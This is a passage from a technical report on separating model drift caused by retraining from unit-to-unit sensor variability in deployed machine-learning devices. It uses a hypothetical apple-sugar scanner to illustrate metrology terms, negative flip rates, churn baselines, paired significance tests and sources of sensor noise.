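# Measuring model drift and sensor variability in deployed machine-learning systems

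## What is being measured, and the terms used

Many devices now contain a sensor and a machine-learning model that interprets the sensor's signal. Cameras in cars feed models that find pedestrians, and light sensors in handheld instruments feed models that estimate what a food or a drug contains. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes during training until the function gives roughly the right answers for a large collection of examples. Once the device is in use, its answer for an unchanged object can change. The maker may have retrained the model on newer data, or a different copy of the sensor, with a slightly different response, may have recorded the object. Separating these causes and measuring each one draws on machine learning and metrology, the science of measurement, which developed as separate fields.

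The example throughout this report is an imaginary handheld scanner for apples. It shines near-infrared light into the fruit, and a light sensor records how strongly the flesh absorbs it at each of about a hundred wavelengths. These readings make up the spectrum, which is the input x. A learned model f turns x into an output y = f(x), which consists of the sugar content in per cent and a flag for browning inside the flesh, with a probability attached. The maker has sold several thousand units, all running the same model. Every few months it adds new scans and laboratory results to the training data, retrains the model and sends the new version to every unit.

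In March a packer scans an apple with unit A, which runs model version f₁. The unit records the spectrum x_A, and the model returns f₁(x_A) = 12.0 per cent. In April the maker replaces f₁ with f₂, and an engineer runs f₂ on the stored March spectrum and gets f₂(x_A) = 12.3 per cent. The input is identical, so the whole change comes from the model. A minute after the March scan, a colleague scans the same apple with unit B, which also runs f₁. Unit B records a different spectrum, x_B, so the result is different too, with f₁(x_B) = 12.4 per cent.

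Customers seldom see either effect alone. If a customer reads 12.0 on an old scanner in March and 12.7 on a new one in April, both f and x have changed. The apple itself may well have changed too, since fruit changes in storage, and if it did, the scanner should give a different reading.

The letter f covers more than the trained model. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) represents the behaviour of a whole robot as one function from sensor inputs to actions, made up of smaller functions that each pass a result to the next. Likewise, the scanner's software smooths and rescales the spectrum before the trained model acts on it, so an update to the smoothing step changes f even if nobody has retrained the model.

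### How the data can shift

A model's training data is a sample from a probability distribution. P(X) describes how often each spectrum occurs. P(Y) describes how often each true answer occurs, where Y is the apple's actual sugar content or condition, not the model's estimate. P(Y|X), "the probability of Y given X", describes how the true answers vary among all the apples that produce the same spectrum. Training is in effect an attempt to learn P(Y|X) from examples. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution behind the training data and the one behind the data in use. The joint distribution of X and Y equals P(Y|X) × P(X), and also P(X|Y) × P(Y). In either product, one factor can change while the other stays the same, and the usual names for types of shift are based on which factor changes.

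Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the maker starts selling in a region where growers pick small, pale apples, which were rare in the training data. Unfamiliar spectra become common, but an apple with a given spectrum is as likely to be sweet as before. The model may still do badly on these apples because it had few examples of them to learn from.

Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, a bad storage season might raise the share of apples with internal browning from 2 per cent to 10 per cent, while a browned apple still gives the same sort of spectrum as before. By Bayes' rule, the odds of browning for any given spectrum then grow by the same factor as the overall odds, about 5.4. A borderline spectrum that used to mean a 20 per cent chance of browning (odds of 0.25) now means a chance of about 58 per cent. A model that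 still gives 20 per cent is out of date, even though the sensor has not changed.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), usually with no apparent change in the inputs. If the buyers' association tightens its rules so that faint discolouration counts as browning, the same spectrum from a faintly discoloured apple has a different correct label.

A sensor with a different response fits this scheme badly. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists hardware defects such as shifted pixels and random noise among the sources of covariate shift. This is reasonable for photographs, since a grainy picture of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian, but it fails for the scanner. Suppose that, at a single wavelength, a reading of 0.50 on unit A comes from apples with 12.0 per cent sugar and a reading of 0.52 from apples with 12.4 per cent. If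 unit B reads 0.02 too high on everything, its reading of 0.52 comes from apples with 12.0 per cent. The same X goes with a different Y, so P(Y|X) has changed, and on the strict definition this is concept shift, even though the apples are the same. Ferreira and colleagues require that the mechanism that generates the labels stay unchanged. That condition holds if the mechanism runs from apple to sugar content, but not if it runs from signal to sugar content, and the model receives only the signal.

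The cause of a shift matters at least as much as its formal name, because different causes need different remedies. Hindy and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along the centre line of a runway. When the camera degrades, the images change, but the aircraft's deviations from the line keep the same distribution. At a new airport, both the images and the distribution of deviations change. The remedy for a degraded camera is to replace it, while a new airport requires collecting data there and retraining the model. In the degraded-camera case, only the true deviations are said to keep the same distribution, and the model's estimates of them may well change. Similarly, Unit B's sugar readings are 0.4 too high even though the apples have not changed.

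### Two meanings of "model drift"

People who run machine-learning systems commonly use "model drift" to mean a fall in accuracy after release. This can happen without any change to the model's function f, which still returns the same output for the same input, because the world no longer matches its training data. Others use the term to mean a change in f itself. The two meanings are nearly opposite in practice, because retraining, the usual remedy for the fall in accuracy, directly changes f.

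From here on, *model drift* means only a change in a deployed model's outputs on the same inputs, caused by retraining it on new data. The change from f₁(x_A) = 12.0 to f₂(x_A) = 12.3 is model drift even if the laboratory then finds that the true value is 12.3, because the term does not imply a loss of accuracy. A fall in the accuracy of an unchanged model is called *performance decay*.

Other terms are used inconsistently too. Ferreira and colleagues note that the literature has no unified naming convention for the conditions that threaten a deployed model. Their survey describes covariate shift partly by its effect, as a condition that lowers performance over time, while Hindy and colleagues define it only by the distributions. A shift in the latter sense may not affect accuracy, so readers have to check which meaning an author intends.

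### The vocabulary of measurement

Metrologists take their terms from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (OIML, 2012), usually called the VIM. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) and seven other bodies maintain it through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM).

A *measurand* is the quantity that someone intends to measure. "The sugar content of an apple" is too vague to be a measurand, because one side of an apple can be sweeter than the other. The maker has to choose, say, between the sugar in the juice of the whole fruit and the sugar in the flesh just under the scanned spot. If the laboratory that supplied last year's training labels pressed whole apples and this year's laboratory took plugs from one side, the retrained model will give different answers even though neither laboratory made a mistake. OIML calls the uncertainty left by an incomplete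 definition *definitional uncertainty*, and treats it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that measurand.

In this scheme, a learned model is a *measurement function*, OIML's term for the rule that turns input quantities into a value of the measurand. OIML writes this function as Y = f(X₁, …, Xₙ) and allows f to be an algorithm. The light detector is the *sensor*, the part that the phenomenon affects directly, and the whole scanner is the *measuring system*.

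*Error* is the measured value minus a reference value. If a careful juice test gives 12.0 and unit B gives 12.4, the error is 0.4. When someone repeats the measurement, the systematic part of the error stays constant or varies predictably, while the random part varies unpredictably. *Measurement uncertainty* is a non-negative number that describes the spread of values one can attribute to the measurand, given the available information. A single reading has an uncertainty even when nobody knows its error. Metrologists often state uncertainty as a standard deviation, for example 12.4 per cent with a standard uncertainty of 0.3. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* gives the rules for calculating it.

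Metrologists do not fully agree on that definition of uncertainty. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record a proposal to redefine it, without mathematics, as "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". Of the roughly 450 people who gave an opinion at a webinar in July 2025, two thirds favoured the change, but half also wanted more justification for it. The working group kept the existing definition in its draft of the vocabulary's fourth edition.

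Two further terms describe the scatter in results. *Repeatability* is the scatter when the same operator uses the same unit and procedure in the same place within a short time, such as ten scans of one apple in a minute. *Reproducibility* is the scatter when places, operators and measuring systems differ, as when a hundred units in several laboratories scan the same object. OIML advises stating which conditions changed and which did not, and a reproducibility figure means little without that list. If a device receives updates, the list has to include the model version. OIML treats any calculation that leads to the result as part of the measurement procedure, so on a plain reading a retrained model is a new procedure, and scans from before and after an update cannot count as repeats.

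The vocabulary also defines when two results agree. Results for one measurand are *compatible* if their difference is smaller than a chosen multiple of the standard uncertainty of that difference. Units A and B differ by 0.4. If each has a standard uncertainty of 0.3 and their errors are independent, the uncertainty of the difference is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42. With a multiple of two, the limit is about 0.85 and the units agree. But both units run the same f, so they share most of the model's error on this apple. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9, the uncertainty of the difference falls to about 0.13, the limit falls to about 0.27, and the units no longer agree. Treating the errors as independent can therefore hide a real difference between two units, even when the uncertainty stated for each is correct.

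*Instrument drift*, which OIML calls instrumental drift, is a gradual change over time in one instrument's readings, caused by changes in the instrument itself. An example is unit A's reading of a white ceramic tile rising month by month as its lamp ages. The definition excludes the effects of any recognised outside influence, such as temperature, so a reading that rises every afternoon because the packing shed gets hot does not count as instrument drift.

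*Calibration* has two meanings, and both apply to the scanner. In metrology it is a two-step operation. The first step relates known values to the instrument's indications, with uncertainties on both sides, and the second uses that relation to obtain results from new indications. Adjustment is a separate operation that alters the instrument so that it gives prescribed readings, and the instrument usually needs calibrating again afterwards. In machine learning, a model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80 per cent of the apples it flags with a probability of 0.8 turn out brown. This report calls the two *sensor calibration* and *probability calibration*. Neither guarantees the other. For example, a perfectly calibrated sensor can feed a model whose probabilities are far too extreme. Chemists who work with spectra also use "calibration" for fitting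 the model to samples of known composition.

Sensor calibration makes *traceability* possible. A result is traceable if an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations connects it to a reference. Unit A's absorbance readings, for example, might be traceable to a tile at the factory, which was calibrated against a tile at a national institute. Each calibration in the chain adds uncertainty. OIML warns that traceability does not ensure that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose or that no mistakes were made.

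"Standard" can mean an object, such as the tile at the institute, or a document, such as one that prescribes how to test scanners. French has separate words for these, *étalon* for the object and *norme* for the document, and OIML reserves "standard" for the object. Below, *reference object* means the object, which may be a dataset as well as a physical thing, and *written standard* means the document. OIML defines "accuracy" as closeness to the true value and does not give it a numerical value. In machine learning, accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct, and the word has that meaning here when applied to a model.

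In the VIM, measurement does not apply to nominal properties, which have no magnitude, such as a country code or the colour of a paint sample. The scanner therefore measures sugar, but flagging an apple as brown is not measurement in this sense, and neither is much of what learned models do. However, OIML allows that measurement may consist of counting, so the share of a thousand apples on which two model versions disagree is a measurand. The draft fourth edition of the VIM expands the treatment of nominal properties with terms adapted from clinical laboratories. According to its minutes, JCGM agreed in January 2026 to put the draft to its member organisations for a vote, with a six-month deadline. The minutes also report a workshop that found a need for terms that both metrologists and AI researchers recognise.

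### The order of work

The equation y = f(x) suggests starting with a comparison of model versions. This is easy to do, because an engineer can run f₁ and f₂ on the same stored spectra, and sensor differences cannot affect the result. Comparing sensors comes next and is harder, because someone has to put the same objects in front of many units. With both comparisons, an engineer can attribute a change seen in the field, where the function and the unit have often changed together. The data in use may also have shifted, and this has to be measured too, usually without knowing the true answers. Many shifts are harmless, so whether one has reduced accuracy is a separate question. The uncertainty of the scanner's output comes last, because it has to include whatever the earlier steps have found. All of these measurements depend on reference objects that stay the same while models and sensors change,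 and on written standards, to which the gaps in monitoring reported by NIST, the US measurement institute, are relevant.

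## Measuring how retraining changed a model

In the apple example, f₁ gave 12.0 per cent and f₂ gave 12.3 per cent for the same stored spectrum. We can infer little about other apples from this one result. To find out what retraining did, the maker has to run both versions on a large set of stored spectra with known right answers.

### Comparing two versions on a frozen test set

The maker first sets aside a fixed test set of raw spectra, with a laboratory result for each apple, and never uses it for training. The spectra have to be raw because smoothing is part of f, so each version must apply its own smoothing. Each apple should appear only once, since repeated scans of the same apple are not independent tests.

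An engineer then runs f₁ and f₂ on every spectrum and saves the outputs. Running f₁ twice is a useful check that it reproduces its outputs. Small models normally do, but *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) points out that rounding errors can make the same large language model respond differently on different hardware, or when the computer processes the request alongside different ones.

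Suppose the test set for the browning flag holds 10,000 apples, half of them browned. The maker deliberately chose a far higher proportion of browned apples than a packer would see, because if only 2 per cent were browned, a model that never flagged anything would be 98 per cent accurate. On this set, f₁ is 92 per cent accurate and f₂ is 93 per cent accurate.

| | f₂ right | f₂ wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
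| f₁ right | 8,950 | 250 | 9,200 |
| f₁ wrong | 350 | 450 | 800 |
| Total | 9,300 | 700 | 10,000 |

The accuracy change is (350 − 250)/10,000, or one percentage point. The 250 apples that f₁ got right and f₂ gets wrong are *negative flips*. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defined the negative flip rate as the share of all inputs that are negative flips, which is 2.5 per cent here. So the update raised accuracy by one point but introduced a new mistake on one apple in forty. A packer who relied on the old flag for those apples will see the scanner getting worse.

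Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide instead by the number of inputs the old version got right, which gives 250/9,200, or 2.7 per cent. The less accurate the old version, the more this rate exceeds the rate over all inputs. To compare tasks of different difficulty, Yan and colleagues also offer a relative rate, which divides the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two versions made their mistakes independently, here 0.92 × 0.07 = 6.4 per cent. The result is 39 per cent, so the two versions share many of their mistakes, but not all.

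The *disagreement rate*, or churn, is the share of inputs on which the two versions give different outputs. For a yes-or-no flag it is (250 + 350)/10,000 = 6.0 per cent. With three or more possible outputs it can be higher, because both versions can be wrong about the same input but give different outputs. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016) showed in *Launch and Iterate* that the two accuracies give little information about churn. If accuracy rises from 90 to 91 per cent, churn can be anywhere from 1 to 19 per cent. For the scanner, the possible range is 1 to 15 per cent.

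Measuring churn doesn't require correct answers, so the maker can also measure it on unlabelled field data. Cormier and colleagues describe a common practice in which engineers run both versions on many unlabelled examples and pay for labels only where the versions disagree. With apples, this works only if the fruit is still available to cut open, so both versions would have to run at the time of the scan.

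In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar published a test that can be used to check whether the net gain of 100 apples could be luck. It uses only the 600 apples that one version got right and the other got wrong, because the rest don't show which version is better. If the versions were equally accurate in the long run, each of the 600 would be like the toss of a fair coin. With b negative flips and c corrections, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), here 100²/600 = 16.7. Between equally accurate versions, it would exceed 3.84 about one time in twenty and 16.7 about once in 22,000. For small counts, Kübler and colleagues calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, and they test only whether the new version is worse.

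The standard error of the gain should be calculated from paired results, because both versions were tested on the same apples. The formula is √(b + c − (b − c)²/N)/N, where N is the number of apples. This gives a standard error of 0.24 points and a 95 per cent interval of about 0.5 to 1.5 points. A common mistake is to treat the two accuracies as if they came from separate batches, which gives a standard error of 0.37 points. The overestimate is larger when the versions are more alike. For two language models that are each about 50 per cent accurate and differ in correctness on 10 per cent of questions, Kübler and colleagues put it at a factor of about 2.2, enough to dismiss a real loss as noise.

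Sometimes the maker wants to show that an update made no material difference to accuracy. A McNemar test that finds no significant difference does not establish this, because the test rarely detects any difference when the test set is small enough. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, recommends an equivalence test instead. The maker states a margin m in advance, tests separately against a loss larger than m and a gain larger than m, and claims equivalence only if both tests reject. Singh's formula for the number of test inputs is p × (1.64 + 0.84)²/m², where p is the share of inputs on which exactly one version is right. With p = 0.06 and a margin of half a percentage point (m = 0.005), that is about 14,800 inputs.

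Singh's formula gives about a 60 per cent chance of success when the versions are equal, not the intended 80 per cent, because both tests have to reject. Reaching 80 per cent requires replacing 0.84 with 1.28 in the formula, which means the maker needs about 20,600 apples. With either value, the number of apples needed depends on how often the versions disagree, not on how hard the task is.

Singh also collected 1,707 published comparisons between language models and copies compressed to use less memory. The typical share of answers that changed between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical accuracy, the two models got different questions right. Gains and losses can cancel in the same way when a model is retrained rather than compressed.

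### Numerical outputs

Sugar content is a continuous quantity, so the engineer calculates the difference d = f₂(x) − f₁(x) for each stored spectrum. Suppose that over 2,000 apples the mean of d is +0.05 per cent sugar and its standard deviation is 0.20. The *limits of agreement*, a tool from clinical measurement, are the mean plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations, here −0.34 and +0.44. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of them fall between these limits. The packer can then judge whether a change of 0.4 would move an apple into another price grade.

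Both figures can miss a pattern, so the engineer should also plot d against the laboratory value. The plot might show that f₂ reads 0.2 lower than f₁ for apples with 9 per cent sugar and 0.3 higher for apples with 14 per cent. With average sugar near 11.5 per cent, these differences almost cancel in the mean, but all the readings would fall at an orchard that grows low-sugar apples.

If the engineer plots d against f₁'s own output, any random error in f₁ enters both axes and produces a slope by itself. Plotting d against the laboratory value avoids this, but a slope can still appear because f₂ has improved. Training a model to minimise squared error pulls its estimates towards the average, and the effect is stronger when the inputs contain less information about the true value. If f₂ has learned to extract more information from the spectrum than f₁, its estimates spread out more, and d rises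 with the true value. To check whether the slope reflects an improvement, the engineer also plots each version's error against the laboratory value.

### How much would have changed anyway

Some of the 600 changed flags may come from chance in training rather than from the new data. The model's adjustable numbers usually start at random values, and the computer presents the examples in random order. A number called the *seed* determines these random choices, so changing the seed produces a different model even if the data stay the same.

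Retraining can introduce many new errors even when accuracy barely changes. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers of the same design that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3 per cent accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, yet they differed on 10.4 per cent of the images. If each classifier alone was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would introduce errors on 5.2 per cent of all images (the negative flip rate) without improving accuracy. A smaller network, trained twice on the same data, had a measured negative flip rate of 6.4 per cent, while its error rate rose only from 30.24 to 30.29 per cent.

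D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is *underspecified* if many different models satisfy it about equally well, so the data and the accuracy target do not determine which one it produces. Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, used the set of near-equally good models to estimate, before an update, how much churn to expect from it.

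A comparison of versions therefore needs a baseline. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) treated the difference between two retrainings of the same model as a floor for the difference between versions. To make the comparison, an engineer trains several models on the old data, say five with different seeds, and five more on the new data. Each group contains 10 pairs, and there are 25 mixed pairs with one model from each group. The engineer runs all ten models on the frozen test set and averages the disagreement rate over the pairs within each group and over the mixed pairs.

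Suppose the disagreement rate is 4.1 per cent among the old-data models, 4.3 per cent among the new-data models and 6.0 per cent for the mixed pairs. The baseline is the average of the first two rates, 4.2 per cent, and the mixed pairs exceed it by 1.8 points. Most of the disagreement would therefore have appeared even if the maker had retrained on the old data. So would most of the negative flips, since pairs with equal accuracy and a disagreement rate of 4.2 per cent have a negative flip rate of about 2.1 per cent.

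The 1.8 points measure the average *squared* change in the rate at which models flag an apple. Let p₁ be the share of old-data models that flag a given apple, and p₂ the share of new-data models that do. Over a large number of retrainings, two old-data models disagree on that apple with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁), two new-data models with probability 2p₂(1 − p₂), and a mixed pair with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Subtracting the average of the first two expressions from the third leaves (p₁ − p₂)², and averaging this over all apples gives the excess. An apple that goes from never flagged to always flagged contributes 1, while one that goes from 50 to 70 per cent contributes only 0.04, so new data can slightly shift the flagging rates of thousands of borderline apples and leave almost no excess.

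So the subtraction estimates the new data's effect, but the result is not the share of apples that the new data affected. The estimate is also uncertain because ten models are a small sample. Since the 45 pairs share models, a confidence interval has to be computed by resampling models, not pairs. The customer has one particular f₁ replaced by one particular f₂ and experiences the whole 6 per cent, whatever its cause.

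A baseline that varies only the seed can also be too low, because any fresh sample of apples, even from the same orchards, would change the model somewhat. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured this effect for models that classify molecules and materials. For each of nine datasets, they drew ten random resamples of one training set, trained a model on each and compared all 45 pairs. Two models' accuracy differed by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average, but they predicted different classes for 8.0 to 21.8 per cent of test items. In three datasets with numerical outputs, the average difference between two retrained models' outputs was 42 to 57 per cent of the model's average error.

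Averaging five networks trained on different resamples cut this churn by 40 to 54 per cent, while averaging five that differed only in seed did not reliably reduce it. With training sets of a few hundred to a few thousand items, the choice of examples therefore seems to matter more than the seed. But resampling changes the training data more than most updates do. Any two resamples have only about 40 per cent of the original examples in common, whereas the scanner's maker keeps its old data and adds to it. Training a third group of models on resamples of the old data would show how much of the 1.8 points reflects ordinary sampling and how much is specific to the new scans.

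Measuring retraining with only one seed per dataset can even get the direction of the change wrong. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of methods that train language models on their own answers, reports results for a method based on majority votes. On the same 175 problems, one seed gained 20 and lost 11, for a net gain of 9. Two other seeds had net losses of 10 and 6, as one gained 19 and lost 29, and the other gained 18 and lost 24.

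Language models add another source of chance because they usually choose their words partly at random. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compared lists of problems sorted by how often a model solved them. On a scale from 0 to 1, lists from two evaluations of one unchanged model differed by 0.202, which is 81 per cent of the 0.249 difference between lists from models with different training seeds. For such models, the baseline has to include repeated runs of the same version.

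In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each version of a model every question ten times and counted a question as changed only if the two versions' success rates on it differed by more than 1.96 standard errors. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, two versions of an open language model, a comparison of single answers missed 42 per cent of these changes. A quarter of the changes it reported were within the noise.

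Engineers also cannot find the flips by looking only at inputs on which the old model was unsure. When Sheng and Lu tried this on updates of open language models, the old version's low confidence predicted negative flips fairly well in multiple-choice questions, but was close to guessing for one set of programming tasks. Some updates make flips more likely. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), adding classes, such as a second defect for the scanner to detect, leaves less room between the existing ones, so a slight shift of a boundary can turn a confident right answer into a wrong one.

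Makers can reduce negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on examples that the old one got right. When Yan and colleagues did this, the negative flip rate of their smaller network fell from 6.4 to 2.4 per cent with almost no change in accuracy. A low rate does not prove that the new model is good, because releasing the old model again would give a rate of zero.

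### Does disagreement make a measurement ill-defined?

If equally accurate models give different readings of the same apple, the scanner may not be measuring sugar at all. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) argues that accuracy alone does not make a model's output a measurement. She calls a learned measurement *stable* if all admissible realizations of the learning process agree about the same object. An admissible realization is a model from another training run, data sample or instrument that is meant to measure the same quantity. She argues that if such models disagree systematically, their outputs are useful predictions but not measurements.

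Her experiment uses the UCI Air Quality data, a public record of time-stamped gas-sensor, humidity and temperature readings. She trained two linear models to infer the temperature, both using absolute and relative humidity. Model A also used the signals from the sensors labelled for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and model B used those from the sensors labelled for non-methane hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. She dropped every row with a missing value, even in columns that neither model uses. She then trained on the first 60 per cent of the remaining rows, skipped the next 20 per cent and tested on the last 20 per cent. The gap ensured that conditions had changed between training and test.

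The two models were interchangeable by the usual criteria. Their mean squared errors were comparable in both periods. To check calibration, she built prediction intervals from the scatter of the training errors, at nominal levels from 10 to 90 per cent. The intervals contained a similar share of the true temperatures for both models. Both also degraded similarly when she added increasing random noise to the inputs. But the size and direction of the difference between the models changed with the true temperature. She presents these results as graphs without stating the values, so the text does not establish whether the disagreement is large enough to matter to someone who needs the temperature.

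Žliobaitė concludes that the measurement is "ill-defined", although the temperature itself remains "well defined". In her view, one model cannot be called valid and the other invalid, because the failure lies in the learning setup as a whole.

The different sensors weaken this conclusion. Retraining did not produce the disagreement, because a linear model fitted by least squares normally has a single best solution, and a new seed would have returned the same model. The experiment compares two instruments of different design, so it changes the model and the sensors together. It is also doubtful whether the two instruments count as admissible realizations. Žliobaitė lists different instruments and sensor characteristics among the admissible variations, but she also requires consistency with "the stated training protocol", and most engineers would regard the choice of inputs as part of the protocol.

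The disagreement between the two models probably has a more ordinary physical explanation. Relative humidity is the amount of water vapour in the air divided by the most that air at that temperature can hold. Absolute and relative humidity together therefore determine the temperature almost exactly, and both models had both inputs. But the formula is not linear, so a linear model can only approximate it, and the gas sensors partly correct the remaining error. Two models that rely on different sensors for this correction will diverge when conditions change. A better formula might remove most of the disagreement without changing the definition of what the models measure.

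Part of the pattern could also come from the pull towards the average described above. On its training data, a least-squares model's estimates rise by R² degrees for each degree of true temperature, where R² is the share of the variation it explains. If one model explains 90 per cent and the other 85, the difference between their estimates changes by 0.05 degrees for each degree of true temperature, and their errors would still look fairly similar on a bar chart.

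A metrologist would treat the two models like two thermometers that disagree more on hot days. At least one has a systematic error that depends on temperature, and comparing both with a reference thermometer shows which. The dataset contains the reference temperatures, so a metrologist could calculate each model's error at every temperature, then correct its readings or assign them a larger uncertainty. The measurand is well defined in OIML's terms, and the open question is whether the two results are compatible within their uncertainties. Žliobaitė's definition of stability requires approximate agreement but sets no tolerance.

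"Ill-defined" is therefore too strong for temperature and sugar. It fits better where no reference exists, as with a "freshness" score that has no agreed definition. Agreement between independently trained models is then one of the few checks available. In both cases, she is still right on the narrower point that similar error, calibration and robustness do not show that one version can replace another. She recommends training several models and measuring their disagreement, which the scanner's maker can do with the ten models it has already trained for the baseline.

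### Models that the provider changes

The methods described so far require someone to run the old version of the model. A hosted language model runs on its provider's computers, so its users often cannot run an old version, and the provider may replace the model without notice. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew attention to this problem by comparing the March and June versions of GPT-4. Cacioli reports that accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent between the two.

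Their test of computer code drew an objection because it counted correct programs as failures if they were wrapped in formatting marks, which the June version had begun to add. The output had changed, but the model had not necessarily become worse at writing code. Scoring rules can have large effects. When Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a language model's text, the same model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent. The scoring rule therefore has to stay fixed along with the test set.

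Later methods look for changes in the model without measuring accuracy. Some services report the probability the model assigned to each word, and these probabilities can shift before any answer changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked them hourly for 189 hosted models over more than four months. It compared each series of 24 readings with the next and raised an alarm only when the test statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. It found 37 suspected changes at 7 of the 10 providers, but none were confirmed. Two providers declined to share details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

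*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the problem as a formal test of whether the model's parameters have changed. The test has to balance false alarms, missed changes and the cost of queries. Retraining is only one possible cause of an alarm, since the provider may also have compressed the model or changed the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation. To find out whether the model has become worse at their own task, users still need a fixed test set and the old version's answers, saved before that version becomes unavailable.

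### How the comparison goes wrong

A frozen test set becomes outdated as orchards plant new varieties. After three years, the stored spectra no longer resemble those of the apples customers scan. The comparison between f₁ and f₂ remains correct for the stored apples, but it may miss flips on the new ones. Cormier and colleagues add that a team that tries many candidate models on one fixed set will eventually pick one that looks better by chance. The maker can keep the old set for continuity, add a dated batch of new apples for each release and report the two sets of results separately. A batch that nobody has used to choose between candidates gives a fairer test of the final model.

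Test data can also leak into retraining. The maker collects scans continually, so a second scan of a test apple may end up in the new training data. Suppose this happens to 1,000 of the 10,000 test apples, and f₂ memorises their answers but is no better than f₁ on the rest. Its measured accuracy is then (9,000 × 0.92 + 1,000)/10,000 = 92.8 per cent, a rise of 0.8 points that would account for most of the one-point gain in the example. The leak also removes any negative flips among those 1,000 apples. The opposite leak, where f₁ was trained on test apples that f₂ was not, makes a good update look bad. Cormier and colleagues note that cross-validation, which rotates the data between training and testing, does not prevent leakage, because the earlier model was probably trained on the whole dataset. The maker has to separate the data by apple, and preferably by orchard and harvest, before training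 starts.

Averages can hide a loss in one group. In Cacioli's comparison, Llama 3.1 was 1.6 points more accurate overall than Llama 3 but worse at physics, and an update in the Qwen model family gained 2.8 points overall but got worse at law. An apparent loss can also be due to chance. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels at random, he found that chance alone could explain the number of questions on which the newer Qwen did reliably worse. A maker that checks twenty subgroups at the usual 5 per cent level should expect about one false alarm, so it helps to specify the important groups beforehand, which regulatory plans for model updates may require anyway.

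Rare classes need particular attention because, in three of Prastalo and Jablonka's most unbalanced datasets, predictions for the rarer class were two to four times as likely to change on retraining. The overall change in accuracy also depends on the mix of classes. The scanner's original totals of 250 negative flips and 350 corrections could, for example, consist of 200 negative flips and 100 corrections among the 5,000 sound test apples, and 50 negative flips and 250 corrections among the 5,000 browned ones. Accuracy would then fall by 2 points on sound apples and rise by 4 on browned ones, an average gain of one point. In a packing shed where 98 per cent of the apples are sound, the same update would lower accuracy by 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 4, or about 1.9 points.

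## Measuring how sensor units differ from one another

The maker measures sensor variability by comparing the raw signals that several units record from the same object, without using the model. Apples are poor objects for this because they warm up, bruise and dry out during a long session. A white ceramic tile is far more stable.

### Where the differences come from

A light sensor turns light into a number in several steps, and the parts that carry out each step vary from unit to unit. The European Machine Vision Association's Standard 1288 (EMVA, 2021) describes these steps for cameras. Some of the arriving photons each free one electron in the sensor, and the fraction that do so is called the quantum efficiency. The electronics convert the collected charge into a voltage, amplify it and digitise it. On average, the result follows a straight line, signal = offset + gain × light, where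 the gain includes the quantum efficiency.

The offset is the signal in complete darkness. Heat frees electrons even without light. Their number grows with exposure time and rises steeply with temperature, so a unit with a warmer housing has a larger offset. Gain differs between units because amplifier parts vary within their tolerances and some detectors catch more photons than others. The scanner supplies its own light, so a brighter lamp has the same effect as a higher gain.

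Some of the noise also differs between units. Photons arrive at random, so the number of electrons they free fluctuates with a variance equal to its mean, whatever the sensor's design. The readout electronics add noise that depends on how they are built, and digitising adds a small rounding error.

The spectral response is the sensor's sensitivity at each wavelength. Light reflecting within the thin layers on top of a chip can make the quantum efficiency rise and fall with wavelength, and small differences in layer thickness shift the peaks. EMVA notes that where these oscillations occur, the peak wavelengths differ from sensor to sensor. Measurements of the white tile can miss this kind of difference because the tile reflects all wavelengths about equally. A unit whose wavelength scale is off by a nanometre may read the tile correctly but misread an apple, whose spectrum has steep slopes.

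Optics vary because a lens sits slightly tilted or the window gets dirty or scratched. Sampling rates vary because each unit times its readings with its own clock, and because makers change the rate between product versions. In *Chemical gas sensor array dataset*, Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta (2015) recorded gas-sensor signals 100 times a second and summarised them with a filter that responds to the change from each sample to the next. For a slow, steady rise, the same filter at 50 samples a second would return about twice the value, because each step covers twice the time.

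Two units with identical parts can run different firmware, the software built into the device. One version may subtract the dark signal before reporting a reading, while another doesn't. Engineers have to record the firmware version with every reading, or a software difference will look like a hardware difference.

### Separating units from repeats

Suppose an engineer wants to know how much the scanners differ at one wavelength. She selects eight units by serial number from four production batches. Eight units from a single batch would probably be too similar, because units in a batch often share a delivery of lamps or detectors. She also avoids taking whatever is on the shelf, since those may be demonstration units that somebody has carefully adjusted.

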